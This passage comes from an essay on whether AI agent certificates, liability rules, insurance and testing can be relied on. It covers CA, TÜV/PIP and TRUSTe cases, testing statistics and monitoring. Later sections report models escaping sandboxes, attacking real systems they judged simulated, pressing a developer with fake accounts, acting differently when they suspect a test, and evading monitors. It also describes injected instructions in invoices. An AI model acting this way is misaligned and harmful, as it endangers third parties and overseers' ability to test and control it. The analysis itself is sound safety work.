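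No court could have awarded damages that quickly. Browser makers may not deserve all the credit, since customers also had reason to leave a CA that didn't know which certificates it had issued. But once browsers removed the CA, it had practically no chance of recovering.

The owner, VASCO, fared better. It estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, roughly a quarter to a third of the purchase price (VASCO, 2011). It expected to recover some of its costs, but the estimate didn't include possible claims by victims. The company told International Business Times that its other security businesses weren't affected. A large technology company could likewise certify AI agents through a small subsidiary and let it go bankrupt after a scandal.

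Damages would have done little for the Gmail users in Iran. If each of the 300,000 affected IP addresses represented one person with a valid $2,000 claim, the claims would have totaled $600 million, more than 46 times what VASCO paid for the company. If those people had instead shared $5 million, the minimum professional liability insurance for an EV issuer, each would have received about $17.

### Presuming that the issuer was careless

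European law is stricter with issuers of qualified certificates, including the QWACs that identify websites. Article 13 of eIDAS makes issuers liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking the regulation. Someone suing an ordinary issuer has to prove intention or negligence, whereas a qualified issuer has to prove that it was not at fault, as Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024) sets out. The current version of the article also gives people an express right to seek compensation for financial and other harm.

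This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because the issuer, not the victim, has the file on the applicant. But the presumption covers only fault, so the victim must still show that the issuer broke the regulation and that this caused the damage. If the presumption raised the recovery rate in the earlier example from 5% to 30%, the careless CA would expect to pay $60 per certificate, still only half of what it saves.

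Qualified issuers can also limit their liability. Evrotrust's *Liability* explains that the company tells customers in advance about limits on how they may use its services, and isn't liable for damage from use beyond those limits if third parties can recognize the limits. A shopper would probably never notice such a limit, but a program could easily read it. An agent's certificate might therefore state that the issuer accepts liability only for orders up to $1,000, and a shop could act on that.

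### TÜV Rheinland and the missing silicone

The most important litigation over a certifier's duties concerns breast implants that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled with an undeclared silicone gel. PIP had been certified by the German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, which is an organization authorized to assess products before companies sell them in the EU.

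After the fraud came to light in March 2010, distributors and women with the implants sued TÜV. An early French decision went against TÜV. According to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court recognized a duty to both patients and distributors, although neither had hired TÜV. PIP's fraud was no defence, because the court thought a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

In February 2017 the EU's top court gave a narrower account of a notified body's duties. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the court was clarifying the role of these bodies more than deciding whether TÜV was liable. The court held that notified bodies have no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if they have evidence that a device might not comply, they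 must take all the steps needed to fulfill their duties.

France's top court applied this rule in 2018. According to Jones Day (2019), TÜV had reported checking PIP's records of raw materials. The court held that TÜV should therefore have investigated further, which might have revealed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. For example, if each implant needed 300 grams, 100,000 implants would need 30 tonnes, and an inspector who found invoices for only 5 tonnes should have asked what the other implants contained.

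In 2021, French appeal courts reached very different decisions in the case. In May 2023, the top court overturned all or part of the judgments from three of them and sent the matter to a court in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further decisions, from January and June 2024, which held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on particular facts. The duty to follow up fits the EU court's ruling, but a duty to make unannounced inspections seems to go further.

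TÜV's main defence is that PIP deceived it too, and French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argues that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. That argument has some weight, because no inspector can uncover every well-planned lie. But a certifier that looks only at the paperwork its client chooses to provide will mostly find problems that the client failed to keep out of that paperwork.

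The ruling on raw materials would apply well to agents. If an auditor saw 4,000 approved refunds in a refund agent's records and 6,000 on the payment company's statement, and ignored the gap, the auditor would be in roughly TÜV's position. But the June 2024 decision came more than 14 years after PIP's fraud was discovered, and litigation that slow would work badly for agents, because an operator may replace an agent's model several times in one year.

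### TRUSTe's thousand missed reviews

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, the privacy seal company whose members had proved less trustworthy than other sites. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member each year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep calling it a nonprofit after it became for-profit in 2008. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total.

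TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called this "far too low to deter future violations". MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes a letter in which the FTC defended the figure as "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. If it was only a portion, TRUSTe may have kept some of the fees for those reviews even after settling.

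The threat of a second penalty was much stronger. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March, after which each violation could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000. Another 1,000 missed reviews could therefore have cost it as much as $16 million, 80 times the original payment.

The FTC acted because TRUSTe hadn't followed its advertised procedure. The case was easier to prove because the FTC didn't need to show that any member had misused personal information. The settlement didn't require TRUSTe to exclude members that sent junk mail, and TRUSTe could easily avoid similar trouble by promising fewer reviews.

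### Who pays for a certified agent's mistake

Suppose Harbour Books buys a customer service agent with an AIUC-1 certificate from Penrose Software, and the agent issues $30,000 in unauthorized refunds. Whether Harbour Books can recover the money depends on its contracts and the law where it does business, but the certificate probably won't help much.

The shop's best claim is probably against Penrose, whose contract may limit its liability to a few months' fees. Penrose may also blame the shop. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the dispute insurers expect, in which the business blames the developer and the developer answers that the business set up the agent badly or gave it too much access. AIUC and its auditor have contracts with Penrose but not with Harbour Books. To recover from either, the shop would probably have to show that they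 owed it a duty and carelessly failed to perform it, as the women with PIP implants had to.

A business that uses an agent usually has a harder time avoiding claims from its own customers. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Some companies use contracts to put the risk on the customer instead. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause.

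If a stranger's agent cheats Harbour Books, an identity certificate at least names someone to pursue. The issuer would owe the shop something only if the name was wrong and a contract or law made the issuer liable for the error.

### The insurance sold with AIUC-1

AIUC addresses this problem by combining certification with insurance. The insurance might cover losses when, for example, a sales agent exposes customers' personal information, or a finance assistant invents a policy or misquotes tax information (Fortune, 2025). Its price is supposed to depend on how safe the agent is. On February 11, ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

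*Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from the newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, lists false statements, leaked data, intellectual property disputes and failed tool actions among the risks covered, with limits of up to $50 million. It is an enthusiastic profile of AIUC as an employer, so it is no substitute for the policy. The ElevenLabs announcement gives no limit, deductible or list of exclusions. It compares insuring an agent to insuring an employee, but a buyer would need to know whether the cover continues after a change of model and whether it applies when one attack affects hundreds of customers at once.

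A high policy limit may also protect customers less than it appears to. Liability insurance generally pays what the policyholder legally owes. If Penrose's contract limits its liability to $5,000, Harbour Books might recover only $5,000 of its $30,000 loss, even if Penrose has a $50 million policy. Fortune reports that AIUC's insurance is meant to cover customers as well as vendors, which would help if the policy lets customers claim directly.

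A certifier that had to pay for agents' failures would have good reason to test them properly. But ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" provide the cover, so AIUC may bear only a small part of the losses. Suppose careless testing saves AIUC $10,000 and adds $40,000 to expected claims. AIUC would expect to lose $30,000 by testing carelessly if it paid all claims in full, but to gain $6,000 if it paid only 10% of each claim. A buyer should therefore ask how much of each claim AIUC pays itself.

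*Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* from Armilla, one of AIUC's competitors, covers "AI agent mistakes", such as incorrect decisions and failures to escalate a problem to a human. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and includes an independent certification of the system with each policy. Over time, insurers' claims records could show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, but only if insurers cover both.

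### Insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies

Companies have had some protection from insurance policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Since 2025, insurers have been preparing to remove it.

| Exclusion | Type of insurance | Losses excluded |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
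| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims from almost any use or development of AI |

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the wording many American insurers use, introduced the first three as optional standard forms in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced the fourth in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). S&P Global cites a report that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims.

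For shopping agents, Berkley's exclusion matters most. A general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered an unauthorized refund anyway, because the refund doesn't injure anyone or damage property, but professional, cyber or crime insurance might. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports that insurers still have to work out which existing policies, if any, cover mistaken purchases.

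Insurers worry that many AI failures will happen at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Agents could fail together too. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer expects to pay about $1 million a year and will rarely pay more than $2 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is still $1 million a year, but a small insurer wouldn't survive a $100 million loss.

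It isn't clear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use, and several have said they have no current plans to apply theirs. Some limit AI payments to a smaller sum instead of excluding them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

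AIUC has an interest in making the gap look large. Its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations, describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. According to Rosanes, the report estimates that more than 90% of this exposure may be in conventional policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. But the exclusions are real, and a company that depends on an agent should check its policies before the next renewal.

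### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that the manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. This rule suits agents, which can become dangerous long after they are sold. Some countries are late passing the necessary laws. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet sent its bill to parliament.

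The directive will not help Harbour Books recover its refunds. It protects individuals, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and ActuIA reports that it covers harm to people but not money lost through an agent's decisions. It also applies to those who make or supply a product, and a certifier normally does neither. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand can be liable, so it has a reason to ask for better evidence than a certificate first.

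*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving separate liability rules for AI.

### Would more liability improve the checks?

The best argument for more liability is that issuers of agent certificates don't yet face a threat of removal like the one that keeps website CAs careful. Until they do, keeping them careful will depend more on the threat of damages.

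Liability could also make certificates more useful by giving someone a reason to read them. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends liability without fault for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes will care whether a certificate predicts them. If certified agents cost it $12,000 a year in claims and similar uncertified ones cost $20,000, it can offer certified operators a lower premium. If it finds no difference, it can drop the discount, and the certificate will lose much of its value.

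The main argument against more liability is that issuers would protect themselves by promising less, as TRUSTe could have done. An issuer of agent certificates could replace "this agent stays within its limits" with "we reviewed this agent's documents on March 3", which is much safer for the issuer but nearly useless to a shop.

Prices would rise too, especially for powerful agents. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 causes a serious loss even after a proper check, and the issuer must pay for it. To cover a loss of $20,000, the issuer would have to add $20 to the fee for each certificate. If the agents can move $5 million and the loss is that large, the issuer would have to add $5,000, which a bank could afford but a small developer might not. Issuers without much capital would leave the market, and the few that remained would be harder to remove.

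These objections are good reasons to limit liability, but they don't justify the near-zero liability of most website CAs. An issuer should owe compensation when it skips a test it promised to run, gets the operator's name wrong or ignores credible reports of misuse. A sensible limit for each victim would be the largest order the agent may place, since that is what a shop risks when it accepts the certificate. As under eIDAS, the issuer should have to prove that it did the work, because it has the records.

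An issuer that promised to pay whenever a certified agent misbehaved, even if every test was done properly, would be making a much bigger commitment: it would be selling insurance. Few issuers could afford to offer this for every agent. But a promise to pay a shop up to $1,000 for any improper refund would be more useful to Harbour Books than the word "trusted", because the shop could compare the $1,000 with what it stood to lose.

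## Whether testing can support a claim about an agent's behavior

An issuer that promised to pay whenever a certified agent misbehaved would have to estimate how often that would happen. EV issuers never needed such an estimate because they only checked whether a company was listed in a register. No register records what a refund agent will do next month, so an issuer that certifies behavior has to predict it, usually from tests.

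### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose an issuer sends a refund agent *n* test requests and the agent handles all of them properly. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the agent would handle all *n* requests properly less than 5% of the time.

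| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures the bound allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

To certify that an agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 actions, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure, and an agent that met that standard could still average 100 failures in a million actions. A single failure in the 30,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in 6,300, or 158 failures in a million actions.

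Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure is an undeserved $40 refund, 100 of them cost Harbour Books $4,000, which the shop could probably afford. If a failure means deleting the shop's customer records, even one is too many, and 3 million trials without a failure wouldn't rule one out. Tests are therefore much better at supporting claims about common, minor mistakes than about rare, disastrous ones.

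ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests for its AIUC-1 certificate. If its agents had passed every one, the bound on their failure rate would be about one in 1,945. But the tests covered 14 categories of risk. If the company divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417, and the bound for any one category would be about one in 139, or 7,200 failures in a million actions.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, which test requests often aren't. An issuer might reach 30,000 trials by writing 100 scenarios and generating 300 variations of each. If the agent handles every variation of a scenario the same way, the issuer has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is about 3%.

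The bound also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker will pick the requests most likely to work. If one phrasing in 10,000 tricks the agent into paying an improper refund, someone who tries 20,000 phrasings has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

### Three versions in five months

An issuer with enough money could run all those trials, but the results would apply only to the agent it tested. Anthropic tests its Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

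This was a large improvement, but it also means the result for Mythos 5 was a poor guide to how Mythos 5.2 would behave. The next change could be for the worse, and an issuer wouldn't know until it tested again.

Anthropic announced one version in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on June 9, another in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that September, and a third in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. An operator who always used the latest version would have used three models in the first five months of a one-year certificate. Even with quarterly retests like AIUC-1's, a new version could be in use for almost three months before an outsider tested it, and a benchmark score like AgentDID's could be for a model that the operator had already replaced.

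Naming the exact version in the certificate may not identify every model an agent relies on. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic returns an answer from one of two other models, Pogorelec explains, so an agent built on Fable 5.2 may rely on three models. The share of requests each model answers can also change. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked less than half as many requests as the previous version's, Pogorelec reports.

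An operator can alter an agent's behavior without changing the model. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple changes, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model or giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses, cut that rate by up to 96%.

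Operators can therefore make an agent much safer in an afternoon by adding a few lines of instructions. But for an issuer, a change to those lines can matter as much as a new model. If Harbour Books deleted them to save money, or added one telling the agent to keep every customer happy, the agent's test results might no longer apply.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in one set of experiments. The two organizations disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models realized they were being tested. A certificate based on the better results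 would be much more reliable if improved training explained them.

In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study AISI published in December 2026. AISI summarizes the study in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Given this figure, an issuer can't assume that the model took the situation to be real. But the figure comes from a single test, and it doesn't mean that the model concluded it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, that it behaved better as a result, or that it was hiding anything. A model might wonder whether it is being tested and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

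Suppose an agent passes 30,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it suspects one. Then only the other 1,200 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the sampling bound on its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400. Even that bound could be too low, since the agent might have suspected a test in some of the 1,200 without writing it down.

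Models seem to be good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The best score across nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Each score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

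There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a finding that models that voice such thoughts often behave more safely. The paper reviews earlier work on a model that researchers trained to add harmless labels to its code during tests but not in real use. Researchers have used these labels, a signal that ordinary models lack, to find cases in which the model treated a task as a test without writing anything about it.

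Anthropic has looked for this effect inside its own models. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. The judge linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, the awareness made the model behave better or worse. An issuer would need that estimate to correct its results.

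Developers can at least check whether their tests make a model unusually suspicious that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation of attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. This comparison is more informative than a rate from tests alone, because a model that suspects a test just as often in real use may behave the same way in both. But the report notes that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

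*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness the researchers measured. A certificate would need to specify this too.

An evaluator can also refuse to give an opinion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. An issuer of agent certificates should sometimes do the same, though it would be turning away a paying customer.

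Tests are better suited to rejecting agents than to certifying them, because bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If an agent steals a password during a test, the operator has something to fix, but the issuer learns less if it doesn't. AISI's researchers recommend treating undesired behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

### Real systems behind a simulation

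Thinking that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models, while being tested on their hacking skills, had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026.

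In all four cases, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

AISI also had an incident, during a test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

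AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

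These incidents show that a model can be wrong about its setting and that the mistake can cause harm. An agent that has practiced in a test shop with pretend money might take Harbour Books for another test shop and order 300 textbooks. The incidents aren't a forecast for shopping agents, though, because the models involved had instructions to hack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

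Nine failures in 43 runs also show that a serious problem is much easier to find than to rule out. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but even the low end is too high to certify the agent.

Making tests safer could make them less realistic. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with little internet access is in a different position from one doing business online, and it may more easily recognize that it is being tested.

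### A certificate tied to a fixed set of tools

Instead of predicting an agent's behavior, an issuer could certify something that software can check exactly. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. It is an extension of the format that website certificates use, and it works as follows:

1. The issuer lists the agent's tools, with each tool's version, permissions and a hash of its code.
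2. It hashes the whole list and puts the result in the certificate.
3. When the agent asks for access to something, the relying party's software hashes the agent's current list of tools.
4. If the two hashes differ, the software refuses access until a person or organization authorizes the new tools.

Zhou gives the example of an agent that is certified to write and test code and later installs a web browser from an add-on marketplace. The agent would lose its access under Zhou's certificate because the hash would no longer match, whereas an ordinary identity certificate would be unaffected.

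The check takes little computing time. The basic version takes 97 microseconds, and a version that lets an agent prove facts about its tools without revealing the whole list takes 13.8 milliseconds. In Zhou's trials with chains of five to 20 agents, the system added less than 0.02% to the running time. The larger burden is probably the staff time needed to approve every new tool.

A matching hash proves that the list hasn't changed, but not that the tools are safe or that the agent will use them well. For tools whose source code is secret, Zhou hashes only the public description (the name, version and request format), so a supplier could completely rewrite such a tool without changing the hash.

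Zhou leaves the agent's memories, conversations and user instructions out of the hash because they change with every task, and including them would keep invalidating the certificate. But a malicious instruction hidden in an email is also part of the conversation, so the hash doesn't cover it. The agent could read the instruction, follow it and empty an account using the tools the issuer approved.

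The certificate also names the model. Zhou suggests two ways to check that the operator hasn't substituted another: using special hardware to verify what is running, or replaying recorded requests to see whether the declared model gives nearly the same answers. Replaying is harder with some models than with others, since the nine Zhou tested differed by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they repeated their answers. After *n* matching replays, the upper bound on the rate of undetected differences is 1 − α^(1/*n*). With α at 0.05, this is the same formula as the sampling bound, so ruling out a difference in more than one answer in 10,000 again takes about 30,000 replays.

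### Permissions enforced while the agent runs

An issuer could also certify limits that other software imposes on the agent. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a "behavior certificate" that lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use. A program running alongside the agent checks each attempted action against the list and blocks anything the certificate doesn't allow. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or the company using the agent can inspect the agent and sign one itself.

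Despite its name, the certificate covers permissions and doesn't predict behavior, which is its main advantage. If an agent can't issue refunds above $50, Harbour Books doesn't need 30,000 trials to find out how often the agent will try. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about passwords and other credentials, which can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

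Neelou and colleagues claim that their framework avoids adding delay, but they give no measurements. Checking an action against a short list should be fast. They acknowledge a drawback to some of the framework's other defenses, which add text that the model has to read.

The limits don't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. Neelou and colleagues describe an agent that reads invoices and schedules payments. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice that replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. A certificate that lets the agent only read would stop the theft, but also every legitimate payment. If the company lets the agent make payments again, a payment to the attacker looks much like any other. Neelou and colleagues sensibly suggest asking a person to confirm the account number. However, their framework puts such rules in the text that the model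 reads, and they admit that models may misinterpret them.

They also warn that a badly configured certificate can create a "false sense of security". Writing a complete set of limits may get harder as agents improve. Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

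### Proof that one action follows a rule

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certifying one action at a time. Before acting, the agent would have to supply a mathematical proof that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The relying party could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

The method turns a rule into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. Suppose Harbour Books will refund exactly what a customer paid, provided that the order is either returned (status 1) or lost (status 2). If *r* is the refund, *p* is the price and *s* is the status, the rule becomes

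(*r* − *p*)² + (*s* − 1)²(*s* − 2)² = 0.

The first part is zero only if the refund equals the price. The second is zero if the status is 1 or 2, since multiplying by zero gives zero. Neither part can be negative, so their sum is zero only when both parts are zero. A $40 refund on a lost $40 order gives zero, but a $45 refund gives 25, and the shop's software would reject it.

For a rule this simple, the shop could do the arithmetic itself. The proof becomes useful when the calculation is long or some of the data is private. A cryptographic proof system can produce a short proof that the result is zero without revealing the numbers. For example, a supplier could show that a discount followed its agreed formula without disclosing its costs.

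Gabbay presents the mathematics and leaves the practical questions to a full implementation, so there are no performance measurements yet. Zhou's figure of 13.8 milliseconds for checking proofs of a related kind suggests that checking could be manageable for the relying party. Producing a proof usually takes far longer than checking one.

Gabbay is clear that a valid proof doesn't show that the rule is right. It also can't show that the facts are true. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel was lost and the shop's records list it as lost, the proof will be valid even though the refund is wrong. Each of 1,000 refunds to the same customer could satisfy the rule unless the rule included a limit. Many things a shop cares about, such as whether the agent gave a customer misleading advice, are very hard to write as equations.

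### Daily certificates and continuous monitoring

A supporter of behavioral certificates could accept most of these criticisms and reply that nobody has to rely on old tests. The issuer could monitor the agent continuously and give it certificates that last only a day. If the agent changed or misbehaved, the issuer wouldn't renew its certificate.

This reply has considerable merit. With Zhou's hash, software would detect a new tool immediately, and a short lifetime would limit how long a certificate could remain valid after the operator replaced the model it describes. Monitoring also collects evidence from real orders, as SmartScreen's reputation system does from real downloads. A busy agent could complete 30,000 of them in a few days at no extra cost to the issuer.

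Renewing a certificate doesn't add evidence about the agent's behavior, and if the operator changes the agent's instructions, the issuer has to start counting trials again. If each trial costs $0.20, 30,000 trials cost $6,000, which is affordable for a new model every few months. For an operator that changes its instructions every week, testing would cost $312,000 a year. The issuer could save money by relying on real orders instead, but then the first 30,000 customers after each change would be using an agent that hadn't been tested since the change.

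The strength of the evidence also depends on how many failures the monitor catches. If a monitor catches a share *d* of failures and raises no alarm in *n* actions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(*dn*). A monitor that catches half of all failures therefore needs 60,000 actions without an alarm to support a bound of one in 10,000. If it never detects a particular kind of failure, no number of actions without an alarm can show that such failures are rare.

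AISI's study gives some idea of how much monitors miss. In its least protected simulated sandbox, a monitor reviewed Mythos 5.2's actions but not its written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The conditions were harsh, since AISI had asked a version without safeguards to escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

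Reading a model's reasoning could help, but models can now do more without writing any. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down its working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they had information that they were being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

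A monitor may also find a problem too late for a daily certificate. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A daily certificate could have been renewed about 200 times in between. Anthropic was searching old records, not watching the model as it worked, so this isn't quite a fair test of monitoring. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so thorough monitoring is possible, at least for a company with that much access and computing power.

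Even with a daily certificate, an agent taking ten actions a second would take 864,000 actions before the certificate expired, which is most of the million in the sampling example. A monitor that blocks bad actions before they happen would be better than one that only advises against renewal, but the relying party would then depend on an enforced limit, as with A2AS, and much less on the certificate.

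Continuous monitoring therefore handles changes to an agent's tools and permissions reasonably well, but changes to its behavior only partly. An issuer could honestly certify that it watched an agent's refunds until midnight and that its monitor raised no alarm. For this to be useful to Harbour Books, the issuer would also have to publish what share of improper refunds the monitor catches. It could estimate that share by planting some improper refunds, although these may be easier to catch than the ones it didn't think to plant.
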